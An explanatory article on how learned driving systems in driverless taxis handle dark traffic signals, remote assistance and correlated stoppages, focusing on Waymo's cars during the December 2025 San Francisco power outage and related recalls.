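# How learned driving systems fail in power outages and mobile network overload

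## Driverless taxis, their software and what they depend on

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries passengers with no person at the wheel. Software drives it, and engineers build much of that software by training models on recorded driving instead of writing rules. When a large part of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, traffic signals went dark and dozens of driverless taxis stopped in the street, some at intersections.

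Driverless taxis run on batteries and carry their own computers, so a blackout does not directly disable them. But the service also relies on working traffic lights, a mobile network and remote staff who respond to the software's requests for guidance. A blackout can disrupt several of these at once for every car in the area.

### The fleets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The number in each city matters more in a power cut, but Waymo discloses little about it. Bloomberg estimated that there were more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, as reported in September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro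 Monat?*). Based on state filings, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Tesla's working fleet is harder to count because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. On November 17, 2026, the Texas state register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Of the Teslas, 773 were Cybercabs, two-seaters without pedals or a steering wheel, and 734 were Model Ys. Nine days later, 1,107 Cybercabs were registered, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The working fleet is therefore probably well below the register's total.

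Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks a steering wheel, announced paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, days after the federal road safety agency allowed commercial use (Reuters, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). The agency's exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Torres (*Zoox Becomes First Steering-Wheel-Free Robotaxi to Charge for Rides*, 2026), though the actual fleet may be much smaller. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, operates mainly in Chinese cities. Baidu put its fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars in May 2025, and the number has very likely grown since.

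### One trip through the driving stack

A car's driving stack is the chain of software between its sensors and its wheels. In a learned driving stack, trained models handle much of the perception, prediction and planning. Zoox (2026) divides its stack into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Other developers' systems do much the same jobs, though they sometimes divide them differently.

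Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the shape of the scene, radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust, and cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights. The cars therefore depend on cameras to tell whether a signal is red, green or unlit. Zoox adds long-wave infrared sensors and microphones, according to its chip supplier, NVIDIA.

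Localization determines the car's position, usually by matching sensor readings against a stored map. Perception uses the readings to identify things that matter for driving, such as a cyclist on the right, the edge of the lane, or a red signal ahead.

Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. In a Zoox vehicle, it assigns probabilities to each road user's possible paths, taking account of the street layout and traffic lights. According to The Robot Report, it predicts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second. When a traffic light loses power, the car loses both the signal that governs its own right of way and evidence about what others will do, since cross traffic facing a red light will probably stay put.

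Planning then chooses a path and a speed (here, stop behind the line and go on green), and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo and Zoox each add a separate check on the plan. Zoox's uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the path is safe, while Waymo's tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such checks are suited to catching dangerous moves, and there is much less for them to catch when a car stays where it is.

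### Trained models, written rules and the map

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder", which combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and produces a list of objects along with learned numerical summaries of the scene. Waymo also used Google's Gemini to train a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, to interpret unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even if the lane past the fire is clear. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behavior (distillation) and installs those.

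Driverless taxis rely less on hand-written rules than they once did. The clearest remaining example in Waymo's documents is the set of hard limits in the checking layer. Even there, hand-written rules are hard to separate from learned behavior, because Waymo calls the layer AI-based. Developers do not publish full lists of their hand-written rules, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of a car's behavior at a given junction comes from training.

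The map comes from earlier driving. Waymo treats it as one more input, a kind of memory, so the onboard computer can use more of its processing for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map can record that a junction has a signal, but the car needs its cameras to detect whether the signal has power.

Developers also disagree about how to join the parts. In the older, modular design, engineers built a separate program for each job and specified by hand what it passed to the next. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor readings into driving commands. Tesla chose this design, and Teslarati quoted its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the corrections computed during training. When the network picks a poor action, the correction travels back through every layer, including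 those that first process the camera images.

Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end design, arguing that engineers struggle to see why such a network acted as it did. But Waymo also sends corrections through its whole system during training. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo notes that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports his remark and argues that the differences are smaller than either side admits. The public evidence leans towards that view. For example, Wayve, a British developer that advertises a single network, shows a separate "safety expert" component in its own diagram.

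The choice between a modular system and a single network matters mostly after an outage, when engineers investigate failures. In a modular system, they can check the perception module's output at a dark traffic signal to tell whether the failure was in perception or in decision-making. This is harder with a single network. Under either design, a company's cars run largely the same software, so they are likely to behave alike at a dark signal.

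### What the car needs from outside

The driving software runs on computers in the car, and no one steers it remotely in normal service. A taxi service still depends on a lot outside the car.

| Outside the car | What it supplies | Effect of a local power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Right of way at junctions | Dark at once, unless a signal has a backup battery |
| Mobile data | The link to helpers and servers | Masts last as long as their batteries or generators; phone traffic may crowd the network |
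| Central servers | Trip assignments, routing, updates | Usually none, as data centers tend to be far away and have their own backup |
| Charging depots | Energy, cleaning, parking | Charging stops, though a charged car can keep driving |
| Remote helpers | Advice when the software requests it | Depends on where they work |
| Retrieval crews | A person to drive or tow a stuck car away | No direct effect, but jammed streets slow them |

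Signals, masts and depots in one district may all draw on the same substation, but the remote staff who advise the cars often get their power from elsewhere. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked developers about their remote staff, and the published replies begin with that of the truck developer Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). According to Waymo's reply, its staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet that then exceeded 3,000 cars. A blackout in San Francisco would not cut power to those offices, but their advice would still have to reach the cars through masts in the blacked-out district. Tesla has one center in Austin, where its driverless service began, and a backup in Palo Alto. A power cut in Austin could therefore affect both the cars and the staff there, and the Palo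 Alto staff would have to take over.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends the car advice or confirmation while its software keeps driving. In remote driving, that person works the steering, brakes and accelerator. The difference matters in outages because a remote driver needs a fast, continuous video link while the car moves, whereas an adviser may need only a few seconds of connection.

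A typical exchange, as the developer Motional described it to Markey, starts when the software encounters something odd, such as unusual traffic controls at a pickup area. The car stops safely and sends the center a picture of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the maneuver only if it is safe. If the agent only has to confirm the car's planned move, the request is called a confirmation request. Waymo told Markey that its cars send requests even when the software could confidently go on alone, and that the software settles the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

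The boundary between advising a car and driving it has exceptions. Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph out of a traffic lane and onto the shoulder of a fast road; as of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken" because companies treat remote assistants as having no role in safety. The criticism has merit, because an agent who approves a bad plan contributes to the result even without driving the car. Developers answer that the software can refuse bad advice, but this protects better against unsafe advice than against late advice, which is the more likely problem in a blackout.

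### Terms for what goes wrong

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now meets. Training lowers a model's average error over its examples, so rare situations have little effect on what it learns and missing ones have none. The training data may include many examples of a single dead signal on a quiet street but hardly any of forty in a row at night, with pedestrians crossing everywhere and impatient drivers edging forward. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that after a Zoox vehicle had trouble at a smoky emergency scene in 2026, the company told regulators it had experienced no other event of the kind and developed an update to improve how the software detects and responds to heavy smoke. Developers use simulation to prepare for unfamiliar situations, though it helps most with those someone thought to simulate.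 Waymo (2026), announcing a model that generates artificial driving scenes, wrote of billions of miles in virtual worlds.

The *operational design domain* consists of the places, times and conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, day and night, in any weather short of heavy snow. A blackout is hard to classify as inside or outside the domain, because the car is still on the right streets in the right weather but has lost something its designers could normally count on.

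A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state the system brings the car to when it cannot or should not go on. For example, a car with a failed sensor reaches one by pulling over to the curb. *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger service in the state, notes that the car ideally ends up out of traffic but sometimes stops in an active lane. Companies and cities have argued over which of these stops should count.

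That argument is one reason the same ruling, Decision 24-11-002, created a separate term, the *stoppage event*. This occurs when a car operating under a CPUC permit stops and cannot proceed without outside assistance. The stop must last 30 seconds to count in monthly fleet totals, and two minutes to require a detailed report on an incident in passenger service. People discussing outages usually mean the two-minute threshold. Ordinary waits at lights, for other road users or for passengers do not count. Outside assistance includes remote advice as well as *manual retrieval*, in which someone comes to drive or tow the car away.

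A stop is timed from the moment the car first halts, even if it halted for a routine reason. Suppose a car stops at a red light, the signal loses power 20 seconds later, and the car cannot go on until a remote answer arrives 110 seconds after that. The stop has lasted 130 seconds, and the company must report it. If the software had worked out how to cross the junction without remote help in the same 130 seconds, there would be no stoppage event, though the drivers behind would have waited just as long. It is unclear whether stops for confirmation requests count, because a car that could have gone on without the answer arguably fails the second condition.

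The filings also have gaps. For April to June 2026, CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists only Waymo in the full deployment program, and parts of Waymo's reports are redacted. It lists Nuro, Tensor, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox in the pilot program, where companies with 300 trips or fewer in a quarter need not report stoppages. Tesla is on neither list.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of many units at about the same time from one shared cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 cars independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment. On average about one car is stuck, and 50 at once will practically never happen. If a blackout raises every car's chance to one in ten, the average rises to 120, and a company that staffs its help desk and tow crews for one stuck car will have far too few people. Stopped cars can also cause further stoppages, because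 their requests for help form a queue, and cars waiting in the queue block streets that other cars and the retrieval crews need. Engineers call these *correlated failures*, meaning failures that tend to happen together, so that one makes others more likely.

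## How the software handles a traffic signal that has lost power

Waymo (2026) told the CPUC after the San Francisco outage that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. To follow that rule, the software has to recognize that the signal has lost power, stop the car and choose when to cross.

Stopping is the easiest part, because a car should stop both at a dark signal and at a red light that its cameras can't see. The software can therefore begin braking before it knows which of the two is ahead. If the hidden light turns out to be green, the stop was unnecessary and may surprise the driver behind. The difference matters much more once the car is at the line, because it should cross at a dark signal when its turn comes but has to stay at a hidden red light, where drivers on the cross street have a green light and won't expect it to cross.

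### Finding out that no lamp is lit

A car approaching at 30 mph needs about 30 meters to stop with gentle braking. If its cameras get a clear view of the signal from 60 meters away, the software has a little over two seconds before braking has to begin. The map gives the signal's position, which tells the software where in the image to look. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a standard 12-inch lamp 60 meters away is only about six pixels across.

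The cameras might detect no lit lamp for reasons other than a power cut. A truck or a branch can block the view. Low sun can wash out a lit lamp, or reflect off an unlit one so that it looks lit. LED lamps can flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure may capture them between pulses. A flashing red light is unlit for up to half of each second. The map may also show a signal that the city has since moved.

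Waymo does not publish how its software separates these cases, but the car's sensors can pick up several clues. If lidar detects the signal's housing, no truck is blocking the view. Watching for a second or two helps rule out flicker and flashing. Most American junctions have at least two signal heads facing the main approaches, and a single truck or patch of glare is less likely to hide both. Unlit street lamps and pedestrian signals also point to a power cut, as do cars on every side stopping and taking turns.

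Waymo told the commission that its cars can confidently recognize dark signals "in most contexts". It said they did so in the vast majority of cases during the outage, when they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The filing gives no error rate, but the problem it describes mostly arose after a car had recognized the signal. The car stopped correctly, sent a confirmation request and waited at the line for an answer.

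### The four-way-stop rule and taking turns

Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver approaching an intersection with signals that aren't working to stop, and then the driver "may proceed with caution when it is safe to do so". When two vehicles enter from different streets at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. Much of the rest is custom, mainly that whoever stopped first goes first. This works well where two narrow streets cross, but when two avenues with three lanes each way meet, a dozen drivers may be at the front of a lane, and few can tell who arrived first.

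The law leaves drivers to judge what is "safe", but the software has to define it in distances and times. Suppose the car is crossing a junction 25 meters wide from a standstill. With moderate acceleration (2 meters per second squared), it needs about 5.5 seconds for its rear bumper to clear the junction. In that time, a car on the cross street at 35 mph travels about 86 meters. A driver who plans to stop may not start braking until about 40 meters from the junction. For more than half of the 86 meters, that driver looks just like one who hasn't noticed the signal, and some drivers do go straight through dark signals.

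The cautious policy is to wait until every approaching car has visibly slowed, which can take a very long time on a busy street. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the general problem. In a dense crowd, a planner that predicts people's paths without allowing for their reactions to the robot may classify every path it could take as unsafe, so the robot stands still. Human drivers avoid this by edging forward to see who gives way. When the lights are out, they also nod and wave each other through (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A driverless car can edge forward too, but it has no driver to nod or wave, and its software has to interpret other people's gestures.

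Before the outage, Waymo was already trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", The Wall Street Journal reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). One San Francisco resident passed on a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without coming to a full stop. This is a single second-hand story, but it illustrates the risk of making the cars too assertive. More assertive driving would help a car take its turn at a dark junction, but it would not help a car that is waiting for a remote answer before it tries.

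### Dark signals in training data

If a car finds the signal dark on one approach in 100,000, a model that gets all of those approaches wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Developers can compensate by searching their recordings for dark signals and using those examples more often in training. To do this, they need labels that distinguish a dark signal from one the camera couldn't see, and some public datasets make this distinction better than others.

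Behrendt, Novak and Botros (2017) released one such dataset with *A Deep Learning Approach to Traffic Lights*. Their system detects signals, tracks them from frame to frame and classifies their color. They trained it on about 5,000 images and tested it on a video of 8,334 frames. Of the 13,486 labeled lights in the test video, 7,569 are green, 5,321 red, 154 yellow and 442 (about 3%) "off". The "off" count is a poor guide to how many dark signals the system encountered, because one light can appear in hundreds of consecutive frames and a working LED that flickers can look unlit in some of them.

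Other datasets differ in whether they have a label for an unlit signal. The LISA traffic light dataset, from the University of California, San Diego, has labels for stop, warning and go, with variants for turn arrows, but none for off. The German DriveU dataset has separate labels for "off" and "unknown". The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which researchers use to train models that predict other road users' paths, has stop, caution, go, arrow, flashing and "unknown" states, but none specific to a signal without power.

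Labeling dark signals "unknown" could lead a model to predict orderly traffic during a blackout, when traffic is disorderly. Most signals with that label are probably working ones that the recording car couldn't see, and the drivers around them were obeying the lights. A model trained on those scenes would learn to associate a missing signal state with orderly traffic. Developers' private labels may be much more detailed than the public ones, and Waymo's software must represent unlit signals somehow, since the cars recognize them.

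Simulation has a similar weakness. An engineer can black out the lamps in a recording of a normal junction, which is useful for training the perception software, but the other cars in the recording still stop and go with the lights their drivers saw. To make the scene realistic, the engineer also has to simulate drivers who hesitate, go out of turn or fail to stop. Recordings from real blackouts are the best guide to that behavior, and Waymo has thousands of crossings to study from the December 2025 outage.

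### Confidence scores in unfamiliar scenes

A car could in principle request help only when its software's confidence score is low, but these scores can be misleading when conditions differ from those in the training data.

Many classifiers divide 100% among their labels, so one with labels only for red, yellow and green will divide it among those three even when the lamp is unlit. Suppose the sunset reflects off an unlit lens and the model produces raw scores of 2 for red, 0 for yellow and −1 for green. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives 84% red, 11% yellow and 4% green, which looks like a fairly confident detection of a red light. Adding an "off" label would help in this case, but the same error can happen in other situations that have no label.

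A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs stayed calibrated on versions with increasing blur, noise and other distortions. Accuracy fell more than confidence did. A standard correction that worked well on ordinary images did much worse on distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks preserved calibration best, though it still declined. The photographs showed everyday objects instead of traffic signals, so the effect in a driving system could be larger or smaller. Cars also have evidence from lidar, radar and repeated observations.

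More recent work tests how well models plan in rare driving scenes. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters scored possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model scores higher the closer its planned path is to the ones they rated highly. Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, trained a vision-language model on both ordinary and rare driving, then refined it with fewer than 500 rated frames. It won that year's challenge with a score of 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, close to the score of the human driver's actual path.

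Learned systems can therefore often choose a sensible path in a scene that is rare in their training data. However, the benchmark compares the model's plan for the next few seconds with a fixed recording, so it doesn't test how the model handles other drivers' reactions, which are most of the difficulty at a junction where the signals have lost power.

### Whether to proceed, wait or ask for help

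At the stop line, the software can take its turn as at a four-way stop, wait for a better view, or send a request to remote assistance. The best choice depends on the probability that the signal is dark and on how much harm each mistake would do. Developers don't publish the values they use, so the numbers below are invented. They measure every harm in seconds of delay.

- Proceeding costs nothing extra if the signal is dark. If it is working and the car enters on red, the average cost is 6,000 seconds. Most such entries would end safely, because the car has stopped and checked for traffic, but a few would end in a serious crash.
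- Waiting costs 20 seconds if the signal is working, since the view soon clears. If the signal is dark, waiting costs 600 seconds.
- Asking costs 30 seconds, and the remote helper is always right.

If *p* is the probability that the signal is dark, the expected loss is 6,000 × (1 − *p*) for proceeding, 600*p* + 20 × (1 − *p*) for waiting, and a constant 30 for asking.

| Probability that the signal is dark | Proceed | Wait | Ask | Cheapest choice | Cheapest if an answer takes 300 seconds |
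|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,940 | 26 | 30 | Wait | Wait |
| 9% | 5,460 | 72 | 30 | Ask | Wait |
| 99% | 60 | 594 | 30 | Ask | Proceed |
| 99.9% | 6 | 599 | 30 | Proceed | Proceed |

When answers to its requests for help come quickly, the car should proceed only if it is more than 99.5% sure that the signal is dark. It should ask for help if it is between about 1.7% and 99.5% sure, and wait if it is less sure than that. The 99.5% threshold follows from treating a wrong decision to proceed as 200 times as bad as a request. If answers take 300 seconds, the threshold for proceeding falls to 95%. A car that is 99% sure should then cross without help, but software with a fixed threshold of 99.5% would make it wait five minutes for an answer.

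The estimated probability that a signal is dark should also depend on what is happening elsewhere in the city. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the cameras miss a working lamp on one approach in 1,000. In 10 million approaches, cars would meet 1,000 dark signals and miss the lamp on about 10,000 working ones. If the cameras find no lit lamp, there is only about a 9% chance that the signal is dark, and the car should ask for help. Now suppose a blackout has put out half the signals in a district. In 10,000 approaches there, cars would meet 5,000 dark signals and miss a working lamp about five times. If the cameras find no lit lamp in that district, there is a 99.9% chance that the signal is dark, and the car should proceed.

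Software that judges each junction alone does not account for an outage that spans several junctions. It might request confirmation at the first dark signal, receive it, drive one block and request it again. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars this context and reduces requests.

### Why the same caution costs more across a fleet

A car that requests help at ten dark junctions in an evening, and waits 30 seconds each time, is delayed by five minutes. Few passengers would complain about that in a blackout. If 500 cars do the same, they send 5,000 requests and stand still for about 42 hours in total. But the 30-second wait assumes that few other cars are sending requests. If the extra requests push the wait to 300 seconds, the total rises to about 417 hours, or 50 minutes per car.

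These totals leave out people outside the taxi. If ten vehicles are stuck behind it, a 30-second request delays all eleven vehicles for a total of 330 vehicle-seconds. Counting the delay to the other ten would by itself lower the threshold for proceeding from 99.5% to 94.5%, even with quick answers. A developer that counts only the effect on its own passengers will therefore set the threshold too high for the street as a whole.

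Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behavior, told San Francisco supervisors that the size of the blackout, "coupled with our system's cautious approach", had created a unique challenge, according to The Voice SF. The cautious approach was reasonable for an ordinary day, when a request reaches a helper promptly, but it was a mistake to keep the same policy when requests took longer to reach one.

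Unnecessary requests for help are also hard to identify in a company's records. A crash produces a report and often an investigation, while an unnecessary request usually ends with the car driving on. Waymo told the commission that, without an expert's review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. An engineer who wants to lower the threshold therefore has much weaker evidence of the benefit than of the danger.

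A good argument against simply making the cars proceed more readily in a blackout is that a change in threshold, including any mistake in it, affects the whole fleet. Suppose Waymo marks a region as blacked out, but part of it still has power. A car there that fails to detect a lit lamp would treat the signal as dark. At the error rate used above, 5,000 approaches would produce about five wrong decisions to proceed, some of which would put a car into traffic that has a green light. The case for a blackout marker is still strong if the marker closely follows the actual outage and cars continue to check for working lamps.

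### Officers directing traffic by hand

In an outage, police officers and city workers often direct traffic at the busiest junctions. Drivers and the software then have to follow their directions instead of taking turns in the usual order.

Waymo has worked for years on handling traffic signals that have lost power. Fudzilla's *Waymo's self-driving car can follow hand signals* (2019) described a company video in which a car responds to a traffic officer's gestures where the signals aren't working. The video showed that the car could follow hand signals, but a few minutes of successful driving are not enough to determine how often it would fail.

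On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall over its cars' behavior at manually controlled intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signals might not stay stopped and could enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems and software older than a September 17 update. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6.

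Press reports differ on how many vehicles were recalled. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871, but Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* gave the same number for an earlier recall over freeway construction zones, so someone probably carried it over by mistake. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, also gives 4,488 vehicles and adds that this appears to be the entire driverless fleet.

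The published descriptions don't explain what went wrong inside the software, but they suggest a problem with memory. If the software bases its decision mainly on what its sensors detect now, it will lose an officer's order to stop when a bus blocks the officer from view, even though the order still applies. This would be especially dangerous at a dark signal, where there is no red light that might still hold the car. The fallback there is the four-way-stop rule, which allows a car that has already stopped to go.

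Remembering the order for longer would prevent that error, but officers leave junctions without signalling to every car. A car still waiting for permission from an officer who had left would block the lane until remote assistance intervened. The software needs a rule for when an order expires, and the right rule depends on whether the officer is hidden from view or has left.

Waymo had made a similar error before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both recalls, the software detected the need to stop but wrongly determined when that need had ended. According to Claims Journal, the agency began examining in November 2026 whether the school bus fix had failed, because most of the violations it was investigating came after Waymo said it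 had deployed the fix. This is a reason not to treat the November update for hand signals as proof that the problem is solved.

Obeying an officer can be risky when other drivers are following the lights. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles was approaching a green light when it began to slow for a police officer directing traffic from the edge of the road. The car and an SUV collided, causing property damage but no reported injuries, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Identifying officers is also difficult. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. The question is harder at a dark junction, because a bystander directing traffic may be helping without having any authority.

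### Flooded roads and the opposite error

Waymo's cars held up traffic at dark signals because they waited too long, but a recall filed in May 2026 concerned cars that kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a Waymo car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The report covers 3,791 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect, as expected when a whole fleet runs the same software.

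The recall followed an event on April 20, when a car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The weakness was apparently in the car's decision rather than its perception, as at most of San Francisco's dark signals. The report does not state the cause. One plausible explanation is that the software treated deep water as an uncertain hazard and slowed down as a compromise.

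Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, such as a shallow puddle or a piece of cardboard, but it works badly when the car should either stop or carry on. Slowing for shallow water delays the car by a few seconds, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water. Stopping is also risky, because a driver coming up behind at 40 mph may not expect a stationary car. The threshold for proceeding therefore has to suit the particular hazard. A developer that responded to the San Francisco delays by making its cars readier to proceed in every uncertain situation would risk more errors like this one.

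Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate on the day of the event, using weather-related limits and changes to its maps. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure and noted that the final remedy was still in development. Such limits work better for floods than for blackouts, because heavy rain is usually forecast and Waymo can keep cars off a low-lying road before the water rises. When a substation fails, the cars are often already in the district where the signals go dark.

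## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars drove through the blackout for most of the afternoon with little trouble. Around nightfall, many of them stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out to wait for remote confirmation, and by 6 PM the company had suspended its service.

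On January 30, Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the day of the outage in written answers to the CPUC. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA, which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the city was asking for new rules and Waymo was arguing against them. Their figures mostly agree, but they differ on how early the trouble began and how much harm it did.

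### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, according to Waymo. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), said its "significant outage" began at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). A smaller, local fault may therefore have caused the signal failures at noon.

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no "notable issues" with dark signals in the first hours, but city records show at least two early problems. The fire department sent a crew to the burning substation at 2:18 PM. When the crew arrived two minutes later, a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let more units in. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that at about 2:30 PM someone called 311, the city's non-emergency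 line, about a Waymo stopped at the dark signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. Two stuck cars among several hundred are consistent with Waymo's statement if it was describing the whole fleet. But Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's emergency management department, told supervisors that her staff had problems with the cars "almost immediately", The Voice SF reported.

At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power, but the ride service continued.

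At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so cars that had sent requests were left waiting. Waymo has not explained why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked. The sun had just set, the street lamps were out, it was raining, and it was the last Saturday before Christmas, so the junctions were probably harder for the cars to interpret and more crowded than at 3 PM.

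Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in. It announced the suspension a little after 7 PM, according to Mission Local (2025), which described groups of two to five Waymos stalled in the rain at corners across the city. The suspension did not clear the streets, because cars being brought in still had to get through junctions where the traffic lights were out. Complaints to the city peaked between 6 and 8 PM.

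It is unclear who prompted the suspension. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to leave the road at once. "They complied", he said. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage, linked the pause to the city's advice to residents to stay off the streets and did not mention the call. Neither side has published the time of the call, so it could have come before or after 5:55 PM.

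Waymo said its cars completed most trips under way before parking or returning to depots. Transport Topics (2025) reported that one passenger in a stopped car gave up waiting for customer support and walked the last couple of blocks home. Tow truck operators said they hauled Waymos for hours before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

### What the counts measure

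Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stopped. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on January 9, its lawyer Jack Stoddard argued that the number was a trade secret because anyone could combine it with a map of the traffic signals that had lost power to work out how Waymo uses its fleet. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether a number alone, such as 75 cars, would also be confidential, and Stoddard said yes, according to the commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the main figures. A few more came out at a city hall hearing on March 2, some of them reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

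| Figure | Who states it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 829 cars | Waymo | Cars that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM |
| More than 7,000 | Waymo | Dark signals crossed on the Saturday |
| 1,593 | Waymo | Stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, from any cause |
| Over 96% | Waymo | Share of those events that ended with the car driving on by itself |
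| 62, and 2 more | Waymo's spokesperson, to KQED | Cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks removed, and cars that first responders moved |
| 42 | SFMTA | Separate incidents that people reported to the city between 2 PM and midnight |

The figure of 1,593 is a count of events, and one car can have several. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Those claims can't be right, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the area that day, and Axios put the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. A Waymo spokesperson made the same point to The Voice SF. The cars that entered the area averaged almost two events each, but some may have had several and others none. Waymo has not published the number of different cars that stopped.

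Waymo also says that some cars stopped not because of a dark signal but because of erratic drivers, heavy traffic, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. A photograph in a filing by the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which opposes Waymo's expansion, supports this. It shows at least ten Waymos lined up on a stretch of Broadway that, according to the alliance, has a stop sign and no signal.

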